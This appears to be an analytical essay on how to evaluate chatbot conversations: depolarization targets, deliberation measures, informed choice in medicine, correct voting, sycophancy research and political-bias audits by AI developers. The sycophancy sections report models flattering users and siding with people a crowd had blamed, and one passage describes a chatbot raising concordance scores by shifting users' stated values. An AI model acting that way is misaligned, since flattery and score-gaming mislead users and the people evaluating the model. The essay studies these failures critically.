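The formula treats every extreme view alike. Suppose Ana starts at 7 on a similar scale about rent caps. She hears the best arguments against a cap, looks up the evidence on building, and can explain her opponents' view so well that they take her for one of them. She remains at 7 and scores 0. Her neighbour also starts at 7, hears that "both sides have a point", settles on 4 because he is tired of the subject, and scores 3. A third tenant moves from 5 to 7 after reading a sound study and scores −2. An American who demanded the immediate abolition of slavery in 1850 would have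 been at the extreme end of most scales of the time, so a chatbot with this target would have tried to move her toward the middle.

Walter defends the midpoint as a natural and neutral reference point, since people who want less polarization don't agree on any particular position. But the midpoint depends on the wording of the scale. In the Ukraine trial it was the policy of the day, so the same opinion could become extreme when the policy changed. In the immigration trial the scale ran from complete agreement to complete disagreement with a statement, and the midpoint was "in between", which could mean support for a moderate policy or no opinion.

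Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far people's views were from the middle and how warmly they felt toward people who disagreed. In two experiments with 1,035 Americans, a GPT-4o-mini chatbot argued against the most extreme of each person's views on Ukraine, the federal budget, guns and energy. Some versions were blunt, while others acknowledged the person's view and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

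The chatbot's style had no detectable effect on opinions. Compared with the control group, people moved toward the middle by 0.28 standard deviations after talking to the blunt chatbot and by 0.27 after talking to the one that listened. But style clearly affected warmth, which was 0.55 standard deviations higher on a feeling thermometer after talking to the chatbot that listened than after talking to the blunt one. So a developer who rewarded only movement toward the middle would have no reason to prefer the chatbot that listened.

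People also wrote more receptively when the chatbot did, which would have improved a score based on the transcript. The difference disappeared when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. An evaluator who wants to know whether people have become better at discussing politics should therefore test them in a new discussion without the chatbot.

Lower polarization can still be useful. A legislature will probably find it easier to pass a budget if its members aren't at opposite extremes on every issue, and Hruschka and Appel chose their topics partly with such cooperation in mind. They also warn against depolarizing a dispute in which one side holds racist, sexist or homophobic views, or in which a minority is struggling for equal recognition. A developer who follows this advice has to judge which disputes those are, so the target is no longer neutral.

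If she wants cooperation, she could measure it more directly, such as by asking whether people would accept a cap that exempts new buildings. Ana and Carla could both agree to that without changing what they ideally want. Warmth is also a poor substitute, because gains in it tend to fade within weeks. Polarization seems more useful as a side effect to report than as something to reward.

### The objection that the standards favour one kind of politics

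The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the ideal behind these measures. She argues that some conflicts between values have no rational solution, and that an agreement presented as reasonable always excludes somebody. In her "agonistic" view, democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who fight for opposed aims but accept each other's right to do so. She thinks democracy also needs passion and real alternatives, and that people who find neither in ordinary politics may turn to movements that don't respect democracy.

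Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young made the related criticism that norms of deliberation tend to favour calm argument from general principles, a style more common among people with education and status. People who speak tentatively, tell stories or show emotion then seem less reasonable, even if they know more about the problem.

The DQI's instructions give these critics some support. If a speaker backs a demand only with illustrations, the coder has to label this an "inferior justification" and score it 1. A tenant who describes her own eviction could get that code, while a consultant who lists two effects of a rent cap gets a 3. Sarcasm about an opponent's proposal counts as disrespect. A union representative who speaks only for her members gets the lowest code for content, and anyone who refuses to compromise gets a 0 for constructive politics, even if the only compromise on offer would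 be unjust.

Defenders reply that deliberation doesn't have to be so narrow. Niemeyer and colleagues note that scholars in the field now generally accept more than formal argument, and the considerations in their own survey can include what it is like to live with a disability. The DRI also doesn't score politeness or agreement. In the example above, the group's score rose even though Carla fully opposed the cap after the discussion. Her continued opposition is close to the clear, lasting conflict that Mouffe wants.

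The evidence on who deliberates well is mixed. One study that Niemeyer and colleagues cite found that men and women spoke about equally in a forum and raised about as many topics. Another found that the least educated participants at Europolis were the least skilled deliberators. The more skilled participants listened to them respectfully. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the standard of skill was fair.

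Mouffe could also object that the DRI still requires a shared framework, but the dispute may be about that framework. If Carla thinks the whole issue is whether the city may interfere with property, and Ana thinks it is whether people can stay in their homes, then whoever writes the list of considerations has partly taken a side. Nothing in the DRI prevents this, although the people being surveyed could help write the list.

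A developer can meet some of these objections by reporting a separate score for each DQI category instead of a total. She can then leave out the constructive politics category and accept testimony as a reason, but keep the code for whether a speaker ignores counterarguments. That code is easier to defend to someone like Mouffe, because adversaries also have to know what the other side is fighting for.

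The choice of measure matters more when software rewrites what people say. A tenant facing eviction may have good reason to sound angry, and a politer message could hide how serious her situation is. In response to concerns about overemphasizing civility, Argyle and colleagues defined quality as feeling understood. They also let people send their original words, and participants turned down about a third of the software's suggestions.

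## Judging a personal choice by the chooser's own values

Some decisions, such as whether to have an operation, mainly affect one person, who doesn't need to convince anyone else that she chose well. An evaluator can judge conversations about these decisions by the sixth candidate target, under which a conversation succeeds if the person understands her options and makes a values-concordant choice, meaning one that fits the values she reports holding. Medical researchers have measured this for more than twenty years, because patients often have several reasonable treatments and no correct one.

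Someone with cancer might refuse chemotherapy because she cares more about avoiding its side effects than about living slightly longer. Her later health can't show whether she chose well. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, compare such decisions to bets, which people should judge by the odds and not by the result. A patient who chooses surgery on good odds and then suffers a rare complication still chose well. Judging choices by later health would also require one standard for everybody, such as that a longer life is always better, and patients disagree about that.

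Sepucha and colleagues define decision quality as the extent to which patients are informed and receive treatments that reflect their goals. Researchers use factual questions to test how well informed patients are, because people can feel well informed and be wrong.

### Counting informed choices

*A measure of informed choice* (Marteau, Dormandy and Michie, 2001) turns a similar definition into a score. The measure has eight questions about knowledge, four about the person's attitude to the test or treatment on offer, and a record of whether she went ahead. The researcher sets a pass mark for knowledge and divides attitudes into positive and negative. A person has made an informed choice if she knows enough and either wanted the test and took it or didn't want it and declined.

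Suppose a clinic offers a screening test to 100 people, with these results:

| | Choice fits attitude | Choice doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows enough | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Doesn't know enough | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Seventy people know enough and 50 of those choose in line with their stated values, so 50 per cent made an informed choice. If the clinic reported only whether choices fit attitudes, it would claim 74 per cent, because people can act on their feelings without knowing much. *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* describes a survey in which 188 of 275 women acted in line with their attitude to the test. Of the 219 who had a clear attitude, only 31 made an informed choice. (Exactly 31 women also wanted the test and didn't take it, so the figure may contain a mistake.)

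The result depends heavily on the pass marks, as *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening* acknowledges. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnancy scans, defined good knowledge as four correct answers out of six. In *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, the researchers planned to require eight out of 13, and to count any attitude score below 24 as negative on a scale from 6 to 30. A woman who scored 22 would be mildly in favour of screening, but if she then decided to go, her choice would count as uninformed. The percentage of informed choices therefore means little by itself, but an evaluator can compare two chatbots with any sensible pass mark if she fixes it beforehand and uses it for both.

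A bigger weakness is that the attitude questions are about the test, not what the person values. The Dutch researchers asked women to rate the scan on pairs such as "frightening" and "not frightening". A woman could find the scan reassuring and have it even if no result would change what she did about the pregnancy. Her choice would fit her attitude but perhaps not her goals. Sepucha and colleagues describe a more demanding method, in which the researcher asks the patient about her goals or treatment preferences, records which option she chose, and calculates how well that option meets them.

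### What decision aids achieve

Patient decision aids describe the options, give evidence about their benefits and harms, and help people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest Cochrane review of these aids, pools 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge scores by 11.9 points out of 100 and made people 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. People who used them were also 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that fit their informed values.

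The reviewers had high certainty about the gains in knowledge and risk perception but only moderate certainty about the fit with values, which just 21 of the trials measured. Sepucha and colleagues found that 13 of an earlier set of 86 trials had measured it, and that their methods differed considerably. Some trials recorded only how many people took the treatment. That number has the same flaw as attitude change in politics, since a rise in uptake could mean that more choices fit people's values or that fewer did. The reviewers' search ended in March 2022, before general-purpose chatbots became popular. The review is good evidence that the target is practical, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can meet it.

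An evaluator should also test knowledge as close as possible to the moment when the person decides. *Informed choice about breast cancer prevention* describes a trial in which 54 per cent of women counted as having made an informed choice just after using a decision aid about preventive drugs, but only 18 per cent did three months later. Their attitudes had not changed, and the fall came mainly from lower knowledge scores. A woman who understood the drugs when she turned them down made an informed decision, even if she has since forgotten the details.

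### Voting correctly

*Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk 1997) applied a similar standard to elections. Lau and Redlawsk argued that citizens do their democratic duty if, most of the time, they vote as they would with full information. This standard compares each person's vote with her own interests, whereas enlightened preferences are estimated for whole groups. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk 2008) describes correct voting as voting according to one's own values and priorities.

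Lau and Redlawsk measured correct voting in two ways. In mock elections, voters learned more about the candidates after voting and then judged whether they had chosen correctly. About 70 per cent of those who voted in the mock primaries thought they had. For real elections, the researchers used survey answers to work out which candidate best matched each person, then checked whether the person had voted for that candidate. National Review quotes their later estimate that a little over three-quarters of voters in nine American presidential elections voted correctly. Tossing a coin in a two-candidate race would give 50 per cent, so this estimate is about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

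The survey method is more practical, but it replaces the voter's own judgement with the researcher's calculation. Someone who agrees with a candidate on every issue might vote against him because she thinks he is a liar. Unless the calculation includes honesty, the researcher will count her vote as a mistake.

Voting advice applications such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat do a similar calculation before the election. The user responds to a list of policy statements, and the application compares her answers with each party's. One scoring rule gives a party 2 points for the same answer as the user, 1 if only one of them is neutral, and 0 for opposite answers. The user can double the points for the statements she cares about most.

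Suppose Ana supports a rent cap, opposes a new motorway and is neutral on raising pensions. Party A supports all three. Party B opposes the cap and the motorway and is neutral on pensions. Without double points, A gets $2+0+1=3$ out of 6 and B gets $0+2+2=4$, so the application matches her with B. If she gives the rent cap double points, A gets $4+0+1=5$ out of 8 and B still gets 4, so it matches her with A.

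The calculation doesn't test whether Ana's opinions depend on false beliefs. She might support the cap only because she thinks it will increase building, and the application would then match her with a party that she would reject if she knew it wouldn't. Medical researchers avoid this problem by requiring knowledge as well as concordance. A chatbot could do the same by asking which facts her answers depend on and discussing them before calculating the match.

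### What a chatbot would ask about the care home

In the decision about moving an ageing parent, the first step is to settle who is choosing. If the mother can decide for herself, the relevant values are hers, even if her son is typing. If she can't, relatives have to decide for her. *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* reviewed existing aids for people in this position as well as for patients. To help them, the chatbot would have to record what she would have wanted separately from what her children want for her.

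Suppose the mother can decide. Before giving advice, the chatbot asks her to divide 10 points among the things that matter to her. It then helps her rate, from 0 to 10, how well each option would provide them. The table also gives the weights her daughter would choose.

| What matters | Mother's weight | Daughter's weight | Care home | Own home with visiting carers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping her routine | 5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
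| Avoiding a serious fall | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Having company | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

An option's total is $\sum_i w_i s_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$th thing and $s_i$ is the option's rating for it. With the mother's weights, the care home gets $5(2)+3(8)+2(7)=48$ and staying at home gets $5(8)+3(5)+2(4)=63$. With the daughter's weights, the care home gets 66 and staying at home gets 54, so the option that best fits the daughter's values isn't the one that best fits her mother's.

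The ratings depend on facts, some of which the chatbot can check. If the carers come twice a week and the mother thought they came every night, a 5 for avoiding falls is too high. Correcting it wouldn't put the care home ahead, since even a 0 would only lower the total for staying at home to 48, equal to the care home's. The formula assumes that enough of one thing can make up for a lack of another. A son who promised never to put his mother in a home may not see that promise as something to trade against company, so the chatbot should ask whether anything rules an option out.

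The chatbot should save the weights, ratings and sources, and which option she preferred before the conversation. To test her knowledge, the evaluator could ask what the home charges, what happens when her savings run out, and how likely the doctor thinks another fall is. Later checks could follow *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching*, a trial protocol for people with multiple sclerosis. It sets out plans to record attitudes right after the last consultation, test knowledge 14 days, three months and six months after it, and ask at six months whether the patient has started treatment. For the care home, the evaluator would ask after six months where the mother is living and whether she would still give the same weights. A fall in the meantime would not show that she had chosen badly.

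### Values that take shape during the conversation

This procedure assumes that the mother already has weights to report, but psychologists have found that people often construct their preferences while answering. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet asked for more money to give up the second bet. Which bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the researchers asked. Sepucha and colleagues note that people tend to avoid risks when statistics describe gains and to take them when the same statistics describe losses. If the chatbot starts with a long discussion of falls, the mother may give safety a weight of 6 when she otherwise wouldn't have.

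A chatbot could therefore raise concordance by changing what people say they value. Suppose 60 of 100 users initially prefer an option that fits the values they report. After the conversation, 80 prefer an option that fits the values they report then, but only 55 prefer one that fits the values they first reported, so the chatbot has raised concordance partly by changing users' values.

A chatbot may have done nothing wrong if a person's values seem to change during a conversation. Someone who has never thought about living in a care home may discover while talking about it that she dreads eating with strangers. Decision aids aim to help people make such discoveries, and in the Cochrane review, people who used them reported less indecision about their values. But feeling certain isn't good evidence of a discovery, because a chatbot could also produce that feeling by steering someone firmly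 enough.

To tell the two apart, an evaluator can randomize the order of the questions and have a person ask for the weights again a week later. If the mother gives similar weights both times, whatever the order, they are probably her own. If her weights follow whatever the chatbot mentioned first, the concordance score mostly measures the effect of the script. Reporting how well the choice fits both her earlier and later values would at least show how much of any improvement depends on her values having changed.

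### Choices that change the chooser

Some decisions change the values of the person who makes them. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach someone what she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Paul argues that a person can't make such a choice rationally in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like for her, because she can't know what the new life would be like or how it would change her.

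Moving into a care home could be such an experience. Suppose that after a year there, the mother enjoys the company and cares less about her old routine. She now gives 6 points to company and 2 each to routine and safety, so the care home scores 62 and her old home 50. If she had stayed at home and kept her original weights, staying would still have scored higher, by 63 to 48. Whichever option she chose, she would later hold values that favored it, so judging the choice by those values would count it as a success in both cases.

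Paul suggests that people facing such a choice consider whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. Some critics reply that people can learn a good deal from others who have made the same choice. If someone had asked residents how they felt after a year, a chatbot could report their answers. Paul worries that a person who relies on such reports gives up deciding from her own point of view. Still, the mother would probably want to know if most residents had changed their minds about their routines.

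The values the mother held before the decision are the most defensible standard for scoring, since she has no others to decide with. An evaluator who uses them should admit that they favour her earlier self. Low regret wouldn't show that she chose well, because people adapt to what they have chosen. The Cochrane review found no difference in regret between people who used a decision aid and those who didn't. If the home offers a trial stay, the chatbot can suggest one so that the mother can learn something about her future values before she gives up her house.

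### A chatbot that agrees with everything

A chatbot can also score well on concordance by repeating the user's first opinion. The son says he can't be expected to give up his job, the chatbot tells him he is right to put his career first, and he makes a choice that fits what he said. Researchers call this social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions, views and self-image more than the situation warrants.

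In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the cases where the forum had blamed the poster. Developers have since released newer models.

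Cheng and colleagues then studied how such advice affects people. In one of three experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as higher quality and trusted the chatbot more. A developer who uses satisfaction to check whether advice fits people's values would therefore reward flattery.

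The experiment shows clearly that endorsement and disapproval lead people to different conclusions, but it doesn't show which conclusion was better. No crowd had judged the participants' own conflicts, and being less willing to apologise is worse only if they owed an apology. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have arisen because disapproval made people doubt themselves.

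### What a crowd's verdict assumes

Researchers can score models against the forum's verdicts when no ground truth exists. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, call the top comment on each post a "proxy for ground truth". For open-ended questions, such as how to be more positive, they compared models' answers with human answers but did not treat the human answers as correct.

An evaluator who uses the top comment as the answer must assume that strangers who read one side of a story can tell who was at fault. She must also assume that the most popular comment represents the readers' views, although a post that split them 55 to 45 can get the same label as one on which they all agreed. And she must accept the forum's morals, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues warn may reflect the norms and biases of a particular population, though they got similar results with paid online workers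 as judges.

The biologist Shaoshuai Meng raised a different objection in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng noted that people flatter each other too, so highly rated comments may not represent ordinary human advice. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider, and they left open whether close friends would have answered differently. Their baseline is reasonable for someone who wants an outsider's opinion, but matching it is a different aim from concordance because the crowd judges the son by its own values, not his.

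A more consistent approach is to give a model each side of the same conflict separately. If it tells both people they did nothing wrong, it is probably siding with whoever is talking. This test doesn't need a crowd's verdict, but it assumes that somebody was at fault, and a conflict can also come from an honest misunderstanding. It works for the care home case only if the chatbot has to judge by the mother's values. If the chatbot treats each child as the chooser, it can correctly tell the daughter that moving fits her values and the son that staying fits his.

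Tests for flattery can also penalise kindness. Cheng, Yu and colleagues count emotional validation as one sign of social sycophancy, and found it in 76 per cent of the models' answers but 22 per cent of people's. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote people's answers to engage more with the other person's view, without changing their conclusions. The tests then classed the answers as more sycophantic. A chatbot can tell the son that it understands why he is exhausted and still ask what his mother wants. Evaluators should score a chatbot's conclusions separately from its warmth.

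### When the chooser's values harm someone else

Suppose the son understands all the options and wants the cheapest home because he hopes to inherit more. If the evaluator treats him as the chooser, his choice gets the top score for being informed and values-concordant. The chatbot can still correct his facts and ask whether the plan fits the other things he says he cares about, such as being a good son. If he has thought about that and still wants the money, the concordance standard gives the chatbot no grounds to object. Correct voting has the same gap, since a voter who wants to take away a minority's rights votes correctly by choosing the candidate who will do it. The problem arises less often in medicine because patients usually bear most of the consequences of their own treatment.

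One remedy is to consider the other people affected. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model read a user's account of a conflict, pick the three people most affected and write several possible replies. A frozen copy of the model then judged whether the user and each of those people would find each reply acceptable. The researchers trained the model to prefer replies judged acceptable to everyone over replies judged unacceptable to at least one person.

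After this training, the model endorsed the user in 34.1 per cent of cases where the Reddit crowd had blamed them, down from 75.0 per cent. When users said they intended to do something harmful, endorsement fell from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrongly blamed more users whom the crowd had cleared. For comparison, the researchers trained another version to stay neutral. When a user admitted cheating on his girlfriend, that version told him his feelings were valid and didn't discuss what he had done to her.

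A veto works well for the son's inheritance plan, because the mother would object. It could work badly for a woman who wants to leave a violent husband, because he is also affected and would object. The objections also come from simulated people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations may reflect the model's stereotypes and cultural biases. Somebody has to decide whose objections count and which are reasonable, and the user's own values can't settle that. A developer who wants a chatbot to challenge harmful values therefore needs a separately justified rule about harm to others, and can use concordance to judge the choices that rule allows.

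## How the designer's views get into a target, and how to find them

The designer of a target has to decide whose objections count when a son hopes to inherit, which claims go on a list about rent caps, and which statements a citizens' jury rates. The designer's own views can affect each decision without showing in the score. This can happen with even-handedness too, although developers adopted that target to keep their views out. A chatbot is even-handed if it gives requests from opposing sides responses of equal depth, engagement and quality. To measure that, a designer has to choose the contested questions, the positions that count as sides, the people whose opinions serve as a reference, the behaviour that the rubric rewards, and the grader.

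### Which questions count as contested

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 topics and finds it even-handed on 90 of them, a score of 90 per cent. The designer then decides that 20 of the topics are settled, so the model needn't treat both sides alike on them, and removes them from the test. If the model was uneven on 8 of those 20, it is even-handed on 78 of the remaining 80, and its score rises to 97.5 per cent although the model hasn't changed. If the designer had instead removed 20 topics on which the model was even-handed, its score would have fallen to 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent.

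Dropping 20 topics at random would remove 2 uneven ones on average and leave the score at 90. The chance of removing 8 or more that way is about 1 in 42,000, but such a result wouldn't prove that the designer had cheated. A model ought to be uneven on questions with known answers, such as whether the Earth is flat, so anyone who removes those questions will remove many of the uneven ones. The numbers would look the same if the designer and the model shared a political slant and both took their own side's view to be obvious. An outsider has to read the list of 20 to tell these cases apart, so the designer should publish it with both scores. She can also ask people of different politics to mark the topics they consider settled. If they mark mostly the same 20, the higher score is credible.

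Researchers routinely decide which questions count as settled. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) listed six economic "misconceptions" for ChatGPT to try to talk people out of. Of the 2,414 people they first recruited, 93 per cent held at least one. One is that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing, a factual claim that conflicts with the consensus among economists. Another is that the federal government should cut spending to balance its budget in hard times, as a household must. Someone who understands public finance could still agree with this because she thinks it wrong to leave debts to her grandchildren. The researchers chose topics that wouldn't all favour one party, which guards against a partisan list but doesn't establish that each question on it is settled.

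### Tests for whether a question is open

Teachers also have to decide which questions to present as open. The philosopher Michael Hand proposed an influential rule for this in papers from 2007 and 2008. *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a guide for students, explains the three rules Hand compared. Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if people disagree about it. Hand thought this was too broad, since some people believe the Earth is flat. Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial if the state's public values, such as basic rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn an answer. Hand replied that this is a sensible limit on what a state may force people to do, but not on what a school may encourage. For example, schools promote healthy eating even though diet is a private matter.

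Hand defended the epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial only if there is a rationally defensible view on each side. In Hand's view, teachers should explain the defensible views on a controversial question without steering pupils toward one. If only one view is defensible, they should teach it as correct, which Hand calls directive teaching.

Whether vaccines cause autism is controversial on the behavioural criterion but not on the epistemic one. The morality of eating meat is harder to classify. A philosopher who thinks that every defence of factory farming fails could use the epistemic criterion to argue that a chatbot should simply tell people that eating meat is wrong.

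Hand accepted such consequences. He examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Aldridge suggests that a critic could reject the criterion or look for a defensible argument on the other side. Anyone who finds such an argument will think Hand applied his own moral opinion. Hand could answer that any rule for separating good arguments from bad ones will offend somebody, and that the behavioural criterion avoids this only by giving equal time to the view that the earth is flat.

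Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, keeps the criterion but rejects Hand's two main arguments for it. Hand argued that a teacher who stays neutral when the evidence is decisive teaches pupils that evidence doesn't settle anything. Tillson agrees with the critics Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith that pupils may just think the teacher wants them to work out the answer. Hand also argued that a teacher can persuade pupils of an undecided claim only by irrational means. Tillson replies that good reasons can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable. He would apply the criterion to "momentous" claims, where being wrong has serious consequences, such as that smoking causes cancer. He relies on agreement among experts to show which claims are known. Expert agreement is more helpful in medicine than in ethics, where people also disagree about who the experts are. Hand's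 *Revisited* (2025) surveys the objections and still defends the criterion.

Other critics would replace Hand's criterion. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy think teachers should ask, for some political questions, whether the question is a live issue in politics. Warnick and Smith would let a teacher endorse a position if she gives her reasons and invites disagreement. Maughn Gregory would have teachers focus on how pupils form and check beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. Some liberal philosophers would restrict the criterion to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, considers this restriction either absurd in its results or self-defeating. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the whole debate about criteria rests on false assumptions.

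These proposals would give a designer different lists of contested questions, so adopting a criterion doesn't remove her judgement from the target. She can reduce its effect by classifying claims instead of whole topics. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as described on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, separates disputes between experts and the public from disputes among experts. The effect of rent control on housing supply is mainly a dispute between economists and the public, but whether to adopt rent control belongs on the contested list. If the designer marked the whole topic as settled, she would take both questions off that list.

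### Which positions count as sides

Audits of American models usually give each question two sides, one for each party. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side.

The designer also chooses how to word these versions. On the US border with Mexico, the mild liberal prompt is about why conservatives oppose immigrants who arrive there, and the mild conservative prompt is about the biggest costs of an open border. The first calls for an explanation of opponents' motives and the second for a list, so a model could answer them differently without favouring either side. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative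 ones did. That could reflect a slant in the models, or the liberal prompts could have been more extreme. An evaluator could check by asking people from both parties to rate how extreme each prompt is.

A model can also be fair to both parties and ignore everyone else. Some tenants, for example, would reject a rent cap because they want the city to build public housing. If the test contains only "for" and "against", the model can leave these tenants out without being penalized.

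A single left–right scale has a similar weakness. A model that leans two points left on cultural questions and two points right on economic ones averages zero, although it is slanted on both. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues conclude in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that audits with one axis aren't enough. They found that closed models, which can't be downloaded, scored considerably more progressive on culture than open ones.

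### Whose opinions serve as the reference

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and asked 10,007 Americans to judge which way the answers leaned. Participants saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

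The agreement between the parties makes this evidence hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But it measures perceived slant, and readers can perceive an accurate answer as slanted if the facts suit one party. The result also depends on who the readers are. Suppose people rate an answer about rent caps from −1 (favours landlords) to 1 (favours tenants). Renters give it −0.2 on average and owners 0.4. In a city where half the residents rent, the average is 0.1. In a country where a third of people rent, it is

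$$\tfrac13(-0.2)+\tfrac23(0.4)=0.2,$$

so the same answer looks twice as slanted. Americans' idea of a neutral answer about public health care would probably also seem right-wing in Britain.

The reference group can be as small as one company's staff. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity standards in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It then used those answers to develop its rubric and check its automated grader. A low bias score therefore means that a model is close to what OpenAI considers objective.

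### What the rubric rewards

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test called Paired Prompts, which the company published in November 2025. An evaluator sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one for an essay in favour of a party's health care policy and one for an essay in favour of its opponents' policy. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. A grader compares the responses on three criteria:

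- even-handedness, meaning that both requests get helpful responses with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence;
- opposing perspectives, meaning that the responses acknowledge the other side through caveats or counterarguments;
- refusals, meaning that the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. The developers have since replaced these models. The highest score for opposing perspectives was 46 per cent, for Opus 4.1. A model can therefore be even-handed and still give one-sided answers most of the time, as long as it is equally one-sided for everybody. One-sided answers make sense when people ask for a persuasive essay, but less sense when they want help making up their minds.

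Anthropic tested its own models with the instructions they normally receive on its website, which tell them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without such instructions. It acknowledges that differences in set-up may have affected the results. Grok and Gemini still scored slightly higher than Claude, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic built the test to make its own models win.

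The test counts all pairs equally, however rarely people ask about a topic. Suppose a model is uneven on a tenth of the topics, including abortion and immigration, and those topics make up 40 per cent of political conversations. The model would score 90 per cent on the test but handle only 60 per cent of political conversations evenly. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to topics that matter more to the public, but the designer would then have to choose the weights.

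OpenAI's rubric penalises different behaviour: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's stance, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively, or refusing without good reason. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Selective coverage counts only in areas with several "legitimate viewpoints", so applying the rubric still requires deciding what is contested. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers scored above zero.

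OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1 response in 1,000 were political, the overall figure would be 0.01 per cent even if a tenth of the political responses were biased. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of slanted questions. The percentage of political responses that show bias would be more informative.

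### Who or what grades

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses in Anthropic's main analysis, including its own. To check its grades, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the responses. On even-handedness, Sonnet agreed with GPT-5 about 92 per cent of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 about 94 per cent. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time.

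These percentages look better than they are because most pairs pass. If two graders each pass 90 per cent of pairs at random, they agree $0.9^2+0.1^2=82$ per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa would then be

$$\frac{0.92-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx0.56$$

for Sonnet and GPT-5. With the same pass rate, it would be about 0.17 for the people, though their evaluation may have had a different one.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so two models could both miss a slanted phrase. People may disagree partly for political reasons, since a Republican and a Democrat can honestly differ about whether two essays are equally strong. A grader that always gives the same verdict hides that disagreement. Westwood and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. The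 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. Those models also correctly identified far-left material 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent for far-right material.

In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic examined why two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed. Their even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response only said that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, or in which one essay was clearly better argued, while Claude failed such pairs. The graders had the same instructions but apparently gave different weight to parts of them.

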